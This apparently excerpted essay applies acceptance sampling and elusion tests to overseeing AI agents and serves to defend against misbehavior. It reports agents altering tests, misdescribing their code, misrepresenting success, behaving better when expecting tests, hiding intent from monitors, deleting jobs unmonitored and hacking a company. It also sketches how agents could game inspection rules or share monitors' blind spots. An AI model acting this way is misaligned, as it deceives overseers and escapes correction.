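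Combining the work of separate teams in one lot can hide an outbreak. Suppose the company's agents form 20 teams, each of which has its own shared file and produces 25 items a day. If 40% of one team's items are defective, the day's combined lot of 500 has ten defective items from that team and passes 74% of the time. The company could instead make a weekly lot of 125 items for each team. Under the standard tables, each of these lots takes a sample of 13 with no defective items allowed, and a lot that is 40% defective passes about 0.1% of the time. This takes 260 reviews a week, only ten more than five daily samples of 50. However, some work waits a week for release, and a lot with 5% defective items still passes about half the time.

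### When an accepted lot encourages copying

When a company accepts a lot based on a sample, it accepts items that nobody has read. If a lot of 500 with ten cheats passes the plan (50, 1), at least nine of the cheats remain. If the company then marks the whole lot as accepted in a file that its agents read, those agents see several accepted cheats. In Vaid's experiments, seeing a single accepted cheat changed most agents' behavior.

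Marking the unread items "released, not reviewed" would be more accurate, but it might not help much. When Vaid removed the verdicts from the team file, the number of agents that copied the cheat fell only from 81 of 84 to 74. When another experiment left out both the verdicts and the sentence about acceptance, 54 of 84 agents still copied it.

A safer policy is to keep new work out of the agents' shared files and libraries until it has passed tests that the agents haven't seen. Vaid recommends running such hidden tests before any system accepts a submission, and letting warnings from honest agents reach the team before that point. Neither measure helps if the hidden tests overlook the same fault. The policy would also slow down agents that need one another's results, and it may be impossible to keep code from them once it has entered the main version. Vaid says it is still unknown whether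 deleting a rejected cheat from the file stops its spread.

### Defects that satisfy the check

Acceptance sampling can catch cheating only when reviewers can recognize it. If an agent's work passes the check but fails its purpose, the reviewer counts it as good. A lot with only this kind of defect would pass however many items were defective, even if reviewers applied the same check to all 500.

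Vaid's experiments show that catching cheats depends heavily on how the work is checked. Every successful cheat passed the visible tests, since that was its purpose, but the AI reviewer that read the code approved fewer than 1% of the cheats. The plan (50, 1) would always accept a lot containing 40% such cheats if inspection meant confirming that the visible tests had passed, but would almost never accept it if inspection meant reading the code as that reviewer did.

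An agent's own account of its work can also mislead a reviewer. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes tests of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2. An automatic grader flagged some solutions as cheating. After skimming them and reading the model's descriptions of them, peralice at first thought the grader was wrong. A closer look showed that the descriptions gave slightly different numbers from those in the code, which concealed what the code did. Reviewers should compare each claim with the work itself or with records that the agent can't edit.

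The company can also examine some items from accepted lots by a method outside its usual inspection, such as asking a specialist to rebuild a result from the original data. If the specialist finds a fault that the usual check missed, the company can add a test for it and recheck earlier lots. This is slow, so it can cover only a few items. Some faults can't be revealed by either method, so a clean sample supports a conclusion only about the kinds of defect that the inspection can recognize.

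### Training on the inspector's verdicts

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's work and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A model could learn to do what its users want, or it could learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Both kinds of model act the same way as long as the grader rewards the right behavior, so their results alone don't distinguish them.

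Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and memos, about what a model's grader and its users or developers preferred, then trained two copies of the model on opposite versions. One copy might learn that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones, while the other learns the reverse. If each copy tends to follow the grader, the model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards, which the researchers call reward-seeking.

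They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the later versions sided with the grader more strongly than the earlier ones. When the documents set users, developers and a fictional European law against one another, the results differed much less between versions, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

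In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the task. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, or the reverse. A late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it had read any documents, so most of the difference came from the belief that honesty would earn a reward. The results were similar in a test where the model could complete its task only by falsifying reports.

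Models that had learned to cheat were even more responsive. The safety organization Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks, during which they learned to alter the tests. For the one based on gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favor of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For the one based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the o3 results come from a single training run and that most of the tasks were short. They also had to assume that the documents changed only the beliefs they were meant to change.

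A company should be careful about training its agents on inspection results. The verdict on an entire lot gives little information about any one item. In a lot of 500 that is 2% defective, one more defective item lowers the chance of acceptance by about four percentage points, and the other 499 items receive the same verdict. Training on reviews of individual items gives a much clearer signal, but it rewards whatever the reviewers pass, including defects they can't see.

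Suppose 5% of items are defective and reviewers can recognize four out of five of the defects. They observe a rate of 4%, and the plan (50, 1) accepts 40% of lots. Now suppose training reduces the defects they can recognize to 0.5% of items, while those they can't recognize rise to 4.5%. The true rate is still 5%, but the plan accepts 97% of lots, so the company would think its agents had improved greatly.

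This outcome is hypothetical for lot inspection, but something like it has happened with AI monitors. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment in which a monitor could detect reward hacking by reading a model's reasoning. When researchers made the monitor's judgment part of the reward and trained the model hard on it, the model kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed its intent. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehavior may change only what a model believes is rewarded. Training can also make agents more honest, but inspectors can't tell from a rising acceptance rate whether it has done that or taught them to hide defects.

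Rejecting a lot has no direct effect on agents that are neither trained on verdicts nor given a record of past ones. It affects the team that runs them, which is the producer that the standards aim to put under pressure. The company can therefore have that team investigate when a lot is rejected, and leave the verdict out of the training data. If the company does train on some reviews, it can set aside other reviewers and checks, keep their results out of training, and judge lots only by those results.

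The separation will be incomplete. If the team tries ten sets of instructions and keeps the one whose lots pass most often, it selects for work that satisfies the inspector, much as training would, though more slowly. The model's supplier may also have trained it against similar checks before the company used it.

### Agents that expect a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested could behave well in the test and badly elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that, during a pre-release test, one frontier model nearly always considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

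A model can recognize a test without behaving differently because of it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls a model "evaluation invariant" if it acts the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Recognizing tests would not make such a model's results misleading. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a choice. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction.

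In a small experiment by peralice, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in a coding environment designed to tempt models to do so. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one environment and took only a couple of days. peralice calls the findings very tentative, but they do show that a model's behavior can depend on what it is told about a test.

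The result of a sampling plan can depend on whether the inspector examines finished work or watches the agent do it. Suppose one task in ten offers a similar temptation, and the company's agents cheat on 34% of those tasks normally and 7% when they expect an inspection. Then 3.4% of ordinary items are defective, but only 0.7% of those produced under observation. If the company openly watches 50 sessions and applies the plan (50, 1) to them, it accepts the lot 95% of the time. If it instead draws 50 finished items after an ordinary day's work, it accepts the lot 49% of the time, which is the correct rate for a lot with 3.4% defective items.

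Sampling after delivery works because the agent can't go back and do the selected items more carefully. It may still suspect that any item could be sampled, but if it can't tell which ones will be, its suspicion affects the whole lot equally. The sample then represents the lot, provided that nobody changes the items or the records before the review. Rerunning a task produces a new observation, so a good result the second time doesn't clear the original item.

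A sample represents only the lot it was drawn from, even when it is chosen after the work is done. An agent may work carefully throughout a trial period because the instructions mention a trial or because the accounts and data look artificial. A random sample would correctly show that those lots were good, but it would provide little evidence about work done after the trial. The company should therefore keep inspecting at the normal level once real work begins, and wait until lots are complete before choosing which ones to inspect. It should also avoid cues that appear only on inspected work, such as a special test account. It can't be sure it has removed every cue, because an agent may respond to details that people don't notice.

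### Relaxed inspection, lots and repeated attempts

An agent could also exploit the inspection rules. This is theoretical, since neither Vaid nor Højmark and colleagues tested agents under switching rules or lot inspection. Weaknesses in the rules can matter even if no agent intends to exploit them, because a team that rewards a high pass rate may settle on whatever practices produce one.

Relaxed inspection is the clearest case. Suppose an agent produces ten good lots, qualifies for skip-lot sampling, and then produces bad lots until an inspector catches one. If inspectors check two lots in five, an average of 1.5 bad lots are accepted before one is caught. If the agent could requalify with ten more good lots and kept repeating this cycle, about 13% of all accepted lots would be bad.

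The company can reduce this risk without doing more reviews. Inspecting 50 items from two lots in five averages 20 reviews per lot, the same as inspecting 20 items from every lot under reduced inspection. The table shows how often a lot gets through in each case.

| Defect rate of the lot | Normal inspection, 50 items | Reduced inspection, 20 items | Skip-lot sampling, 50 items from two lots in five |
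|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 74% | 94% | 89% |
| 5% | 28% | 74% | 71% |
| 40% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 60% |

Reduced inspection is slightly worse than skip-lot sampling at detecting mildly bad lots, but far better at detecting very bad ones. Skip-lot sampling makes sense in a factory where setting up an inspection is expensive, but inspecting 20 support replies takes little more than the time to read them. Reduced inspection can still miss agents that cheat at a low rate, because it passes about three-quarters of lots that are 5% defective. To check whether the defect rate has risen, the company could return to normal inspection for some weeks, picked at random after the work is complete.

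If agents decide which items belong to a lot, they could dilute bad work with good. Suppose one workflow produces 100 items, half of them defective. If those items formed a separate lot, it would almost certainly fail. If they were spread evenly over five lots of 500 that had no other defects, each lot would be 2% defective, and about 35 of the 50 defective items would be released on average. The company should assign items to lots itself, using its own records of the workflow, the model version and the time. An agent might still influence those records, for example by choosing each task's category.

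The company can count each task it assigned as one item, and count the item as defective if any part of the result is defective. This stops agents from lowering the defect rate by splitting good work into several pull requests. The rule is harder to apply when agents assign tasks to one another, because the company would have to trace each piece back to the original request from a person or another system. Even then, a large request would count the same as a small one.

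Repeated attempts raise the chance that bad work passes, whether a person or a program inspects it. An unchanged lot of 500 that is 5% defective has a 26% chance of passing the plan (50, 1) once, and about a 60% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. If an automatic check wrongly passes 5% of bad items and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrong pass in 20 attempts is 64%.

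When a rejected lot comes back unchanged, reviewers can combine the results from every attempt instead of starting again. After three attempts under the plan (50, 1), they have read 150 different items from the lot of 500. If they accept the lot only when at most three of those items are defective, a lot that is 5% defective passes about 3% of the time, instead of about 60% with three separate verdicts. A lot that is 1% defective passes about 97% of the time. The company should log every attempt, including those that agents abandon, and identify the work by the original request so that rejected work can't return as a new lot.

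The company can no longer validly add up the results once the agents have changed the lot. Only a genuine repair deserves a new inspection, but a few superficial edits also produce a new version. Before allowing another attempt, the company can require the team to identify the cause of the rejection and show what it changed. The company would still have to judge whether the explanation is correct, and defects with a different cause may remain in the items that nobody has read.

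## Automatic screening with a random check of what it passes

An AI reviewer could read all 500 of the company's daily deliverables and flag the suspicious ones for people to read. No person would see the items it passed before they went out. Lawyers had this problem before AI agents existed. In a US lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of its emails and files and hand over those relevant to the case. Software scores the documents, lawyers read those with high scores, and the rest go into a discard pile.

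### The elusion test

Lawyers read a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate how many relevant ones the software missed. They call this an elusion test, and the elusion rate is the share of discarded documents that are relevant.

Suppose the software discards 980,000 of a million documents. Lawyers read the other 20,000 and find that 16,000 are relevant. They then read 1,500 random documents from the discard pile and find six relevant ones. The estimated elusion rate is 0.4%, or about 3,900 relevant documents in the discard pile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.15% to 0.87%, or from about 1,400 to 8,500 documents.

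The miss rate, the share of all relevant documents that ended up in the discard pile, matters more. It is about 20% here, with an interval from 8% to 35%.

The same elusion rate can go with a much worse miss rate. If the lawyers had found only 1,000 relevant documents among the 20,000, an elusion rate of 0.4% would mean the software had missed about 80% of the relevant documents. The elusion rate is low only because almost everything in the collection is irrelevant, and even discarding all million documents unread would have produced a rate of 0.5%.

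Even a sample with no relevant documents might not show that the screening missed few of them. If 1,500 sampled documents contain no relevant ones, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the elusion rate at 0.2%. At that limit, the screening would have missed 1,960 relevant documents, nearly twice as many as the lawyers found.

### What the AI companies' figures count

AI companies screen their own agents in a similar way, but they publish little about what their screening misses. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a November 2026 report by the safety organization Apollo Research, collects their figures. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts (records of agents' sessions) a week, and people read roughly 50.

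Apollo combined figures from two Anthropic documents. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives the rate of flagging as one to two transcripts per thousand. A risk report published in August, which covers February to July, gives how many transcripts people read. Together they imply a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read at most one in a million. That total covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and traffic may have changed between the two documents.

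The 50 are not a random sample of the 100,000 either, because a second automated stage filters out likely false alarms and passes on the rest. So people can't tell from reading them how often the first monitor is wrong.

The monitors also skip some traffic. A blog post about the risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that they read 100% of some kinds of agent output, 25% of tool calls with significant effects from common coding agents, and 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tools. According to the post, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all happened in the last group. In another incident, agents that were not monitored at all deleted a large number of computing jobs, and the company found out only because the jobs were gone.

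Apollo infers that between 0.001% and 0.01% of sessions by OpenAI's internal coding agents were escalated for review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a different OpenAI system. In its illustration, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where agents can work without asking permission. An AI reviewer examines the 720 that would reach outside it and denies seven. The agent finds a safer alternative for four of those and asks the user about the other three. This rate of seven in 10,000 can't be compared with Apollo's because it counts blocked actions rather than escalated sessions.

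None of these percentages is a miss rate, but Anthropic's later searches did find misses. According to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar, one incident from April 2026 went undetected for about three months. Two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, Anthropic began the review that uncovered the April incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a larger search that flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review and did not find an incident from January until August.

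### Why flagged cases don't reveal misses

Suppose the AI reviewer flags 25 of the company's 500 deliverables each day. After 20 working days, it has flagged 500 of 10,000. People check the flagged items and find that 200 are defective and 300 are good, so 60% of the flags were false alarms. The company still can't tell how many defects the reviewer missed, because the flagged items would look the same whether the 9,500 passed items contained no defects or 1,000.

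A careless calculation would give a miss rate of zero, because the AI reviewer flagged every defective item the company knows about. Statisticians call this verification bias.

The company has time for 50 reviews a day, so it can spend the other 25 on randomly chosen items that the AI reviewer passed. If all 500 of these reviews over 20 days find no defects, the 95% upper limit on missed defects is 55. The AI reviewer caught 200, so its miss rate is at most about 22%. If people instead find three defects, the estimate is 57 missed defects, with an interval from about 12 to 165, so the miss rate could be from 6% to 45%.

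It would take about 1,160 clean reviews to show that the AI reviewer misses no more than 10%, and about 4,300, nearly half of everything it passed, to show that it misses no more than 2%.

Concentrating human review on items that the AI reviewer only just passed usually finds more defects, but it can leave more uncertainty about the rest. Suppose 500 of the passed items have scores near the threshold, and people read 250 of those and 250 of the other 9,000. If they find no defects, the 9,000 could still contain 106, compared with 55 among all 9,500 passed items if people had read an ordinary random sample of 500 and found none.

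Random checks by people are impractical for finding very rare misconduct. If one unflagged transcript in 100,000 at Anthropic involved serious misconduct, there would be 500 to 1,000 of them every week. People would have to read about 300,000 random unflagged transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding one, which would take 115 years at 50 a week. Even if all 50 transcripts read in a week were clean, there could still be three million or more bad ones among that week's unflagged transcripts.

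A developer can have a stronger, more expensive AI model reread a large random sample of the unflagged transcripts, and have people read what that model flags. This reveals some of the first monitor's misses, but not those the second model also misses. The developer can also plant known misconduct. Apollo proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Apollo found no published test of human review at any company.

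OpenAI tested its AI reviewer on synthetic cases. Trębacz and colleagues report that it denied 90.3% of overeager actions, such as weakening security or doing something irreversible. In tests of remote code execution, stolen secrets and uploads to outside sites, it denied 99.3% of actions prompted by malicious instructions hidden in what the agent read. That rate fell to 90.2% when other categories, such as destructive deletions, were included, although many of the additional misses were arguably too minor to block. Synthetic cases can test for dangers too rare to appear in a random sample of approved actions, but only if somebody thought of them. The random sample could reveal an unexpected problem if it was reasonably common.

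### How well AI auditors detect cheating

People investigating past incidents also depend on AI to read the records. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into OpenAI agents that had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long, and a message board with 1.2 million file fragments. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyze these records, and its staff worried that the models' accounts might be inaccurate.

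OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* summarizes a study of how reliable AI auditors are. OpenAI's GPT-5 caught about 98% of reward hacking in agents' logs but missed some subtle cases. Auditors caught 71% to 81% of sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), but all the sandbagging cases were synthetic. The auditors raised about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. Reviewers reading 50 flags a week would need almost two years to get through all 5,000.

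The ratio of false alarms to catches depends on how common cheating is. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%. In one, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one it couldn't convert. About 2% of sessions included severe attempts to evade monitoring, and the two groups may overlap.

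Suppose 2% of sessions contain cheating and an auditor catches 98% of them. If it raises three false alarms for every two catches, it wrongly flags about 3% of honest sessions. If only 0.1% of sessions contained cheating, the same auditor would raise about 31 false alarms for each catch. So when agents cheat less often, each flag is less likely to be correct, even if the auditor is just as accurate.

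The false alarm rate also depends on the kind of honest work being screened. An agent that tries hard and fails may leave a log that resembles cheating. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) therefore reports false alarms separately for honest failures and honest successes, and finds that a more capable monitor is better at telling reward hacking from honest failure. The paper's main success criterion still allowed false alarms on up to 20% of honest failures. An auditor tested mainly on successful work could raise far more false alarms than expected when agents attempt difficult tasks.

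Auditors can miss more cheating when they see less of the work. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), agents allowed to cheat did so in 505 runs, and a review panel that saw only their final submissions cleared 33 of those runs (6.5%). The cheats that raised scores the most got past the panel least often. Reading more of the execution history helped expose questionable choices, but it did not always settle whether the agent's method supported its scientific claim.

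### Errors that the agent and the reviewer share

An AI reviewer may be built from the same model as the agent it checks, or from a closely related one. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) notes that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. Anthropic's risk report describes versions of Claude Opus monitoring the company's Claude agents. OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to review the actions of its coding agent, Codex.

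A reviewer that makes the same errors as the agent can be much less useful than it appears in tests. Suppose 10% of an agent's first drafts are defective, and its model can recognize 80% of those defects. If the agent checks its own work and fixes every defect it recognizes, 2% of the finished items are still defective. A reviewer built from the same model, with the same blind spots, would miss all of them, even though it would catch 80% of the defects in a test that used the first drafts.

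There is good evidence that AI reviewers make systematic errors. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Jiang and colleagues, who tested 26 AI judges of code and found that their verdicts could be altered by changes that should not matter, such as different variable names or a misleading comment. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested 11 AI judges of whether text was safe and found that apologetic or wordy phrasing could change the result substantially. An agent with the same habits as one of these judges might write in the way that judge favors.

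It is less clear how often an agent and its reviewer make the same mistake in ordinary work. Apollo says that monitors may share blind spots with the agents they oversee, but gives no rate. The incidents at Anthropic suggest one way a shared mistake could happen. According to Casar's office, the model Mythos 5 recognized that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. A related model reviewing that reasoning might accept it too, although nobody has shown that this happened.

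The company can measure shared errors on its own work by having people read a random sample of items that the AI reviewer passed, then giving the defective ones to an AI reviewer from another developer. If the second reviewer catches most of the defects, using both would help. If it misses them too, the company needs a different kind of check, such as running the code or comparing a refund with the payment records. A stronger model from the same developer may also help. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at detecting risks and at judging what the user wanted.

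### Combining AI scores with human labels

If the company knows how often its AI reviewer is wrong, it can use the reviewer's verdicts as evidence about a lot without assuming they are correct. Ham and colleagues developed SCALE, a method for this that decides for each item whether to consult the AI model, a person, or both.

The user first chooses two defect rates to tell apart, along with a producer's risk and a consumer's risk. Suppose the company chooses defect rates of 1% and 8%, with the customary risks of 5% and 10%.

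The test keeps a running likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the lot is 8% defective divided by their probability if it is 1% defective. The ratio starts at 1, and each new result multiplies it by some factor. In a simplified version, the company rejects the lot when the ratio reaches 20 and accepts it when the ratio falls to 0.1. These boundaries keep both risks within their limits.

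Suppose the AI reviewer flags 90% of defective items and 5% of good ones. It then flags 11.8% of all items in the worse lot and 5.85% in the better one, so a flag multiplies the ratio by 11.8/5.85, or about 2.

| Result for one item | Factor |
|---|---|
| A person finds it defective | 8 |
| A person finds it good | 0.93 |
| The AI reviewer flags it and nobody checks | 2.0 |
| The AI reviewer passes it and nobody checks | 0.94 |

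A pass from the AI reviewer is almost as strong evidence that an item is good as a pass from a person, and it costs much less. A flag is ambiguous, so a human check is worth more on a flagged item, where it changes the factor from 2 to either 8 or 0.93. On a passed item, it would almost always change the factor only from 0.94 to 0.93.

Before each step, SCALE compares how much evidence each option is likely to add with what it costs. It stops when the ratio reaches a boundary. The number of items available is fixed in advance, and if they run out first, a fallback test chosen beforehand decides. Ham and colleagues prove that this controls both risks for any number of items. They also prove that when the permitted risks are very small, no other valid method can cost much less.

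The table compares approximate average costs for a lot that is 1% defective, if a human review costs $40 and an AI review costs $5. The first row shows the smallest fixed plan that meets both risk limits, in which the lot is accepted if a plain random sample of 65 items contains at most two defective ones.

| Method | Human reviews | AI reviews | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random sample, read by people | 65 | 0 | $2,600 |
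| People read one item at a time and stop at a boundary | 42 | 0 | $1,700 |
| AI reviewer alone, stopping at a boundary | 0 | 104 | $520 |
| AI reviewer first, people check the flags | 2.7 | 46 | $340 |

Much of the saving over a fixed sample comes from stopping early, which needs no AI. Combining human and AI review costs about a third less than using the AI reviewer alone. Ham and colleagues report similar savings in their own numerical experiments, up to 36% as they varied the cost of human review and up to 39% as they tightened the risk limits. Both figures are relative to the cheaper of using only people or only AI. When human review is very cheap or very expensive, SCALE behaves almost like one of those two methods and saves little.

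### What the method assumes

SCALE treats every human label as correct, so the calculated risks no longer hold if people miss defects. As with any sampling plan, a lot whose defect rate falls between the two chosen rates might be accepted or rejected.

The company also has to know the AI reviewer's error rates. When the rates are unknown, Ham and colleagues collect a pilot sample in which both the AI model and a person judge every item, and then allow for the uncertainty in the estimates. This can be expensive when defects are rare. If 1% of items are defective, the company would have to review about 2,000 to find 20 defective ones, and the human reviews alone would cost $80,000. The combined method's savings over the fixed sample would cover that cost after about 35 lots, provided the agents and the AI reviewer didn't change in the meantime. Seeding defects would cost less, but the estimates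 would be accurate only if the seeded defects were as hard to catch as real ones.

The test can fail when a new kind of defect appears. Suppose a model update gives 8% of items a defect that the AI reviewer can't recognize. The reviewer flags these items no more often than good ones, so people see only the few that it flags by accident. The simplified test would accept more than 99% of such lots, although its designers meant to accept no more than 10%. The test saves people time because they rarely read passed items, but most of the new defects are in those items.

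The company could therefore also review ten randomly chosen items a day from those the AI reviewer passed, at a cost of $400. These checks would have a 57% chance of finding the new defect on the first day and a 98% chance within five days. With them, the total cost would be about $740 per lot, well below the $2,600 for the fixed sample.
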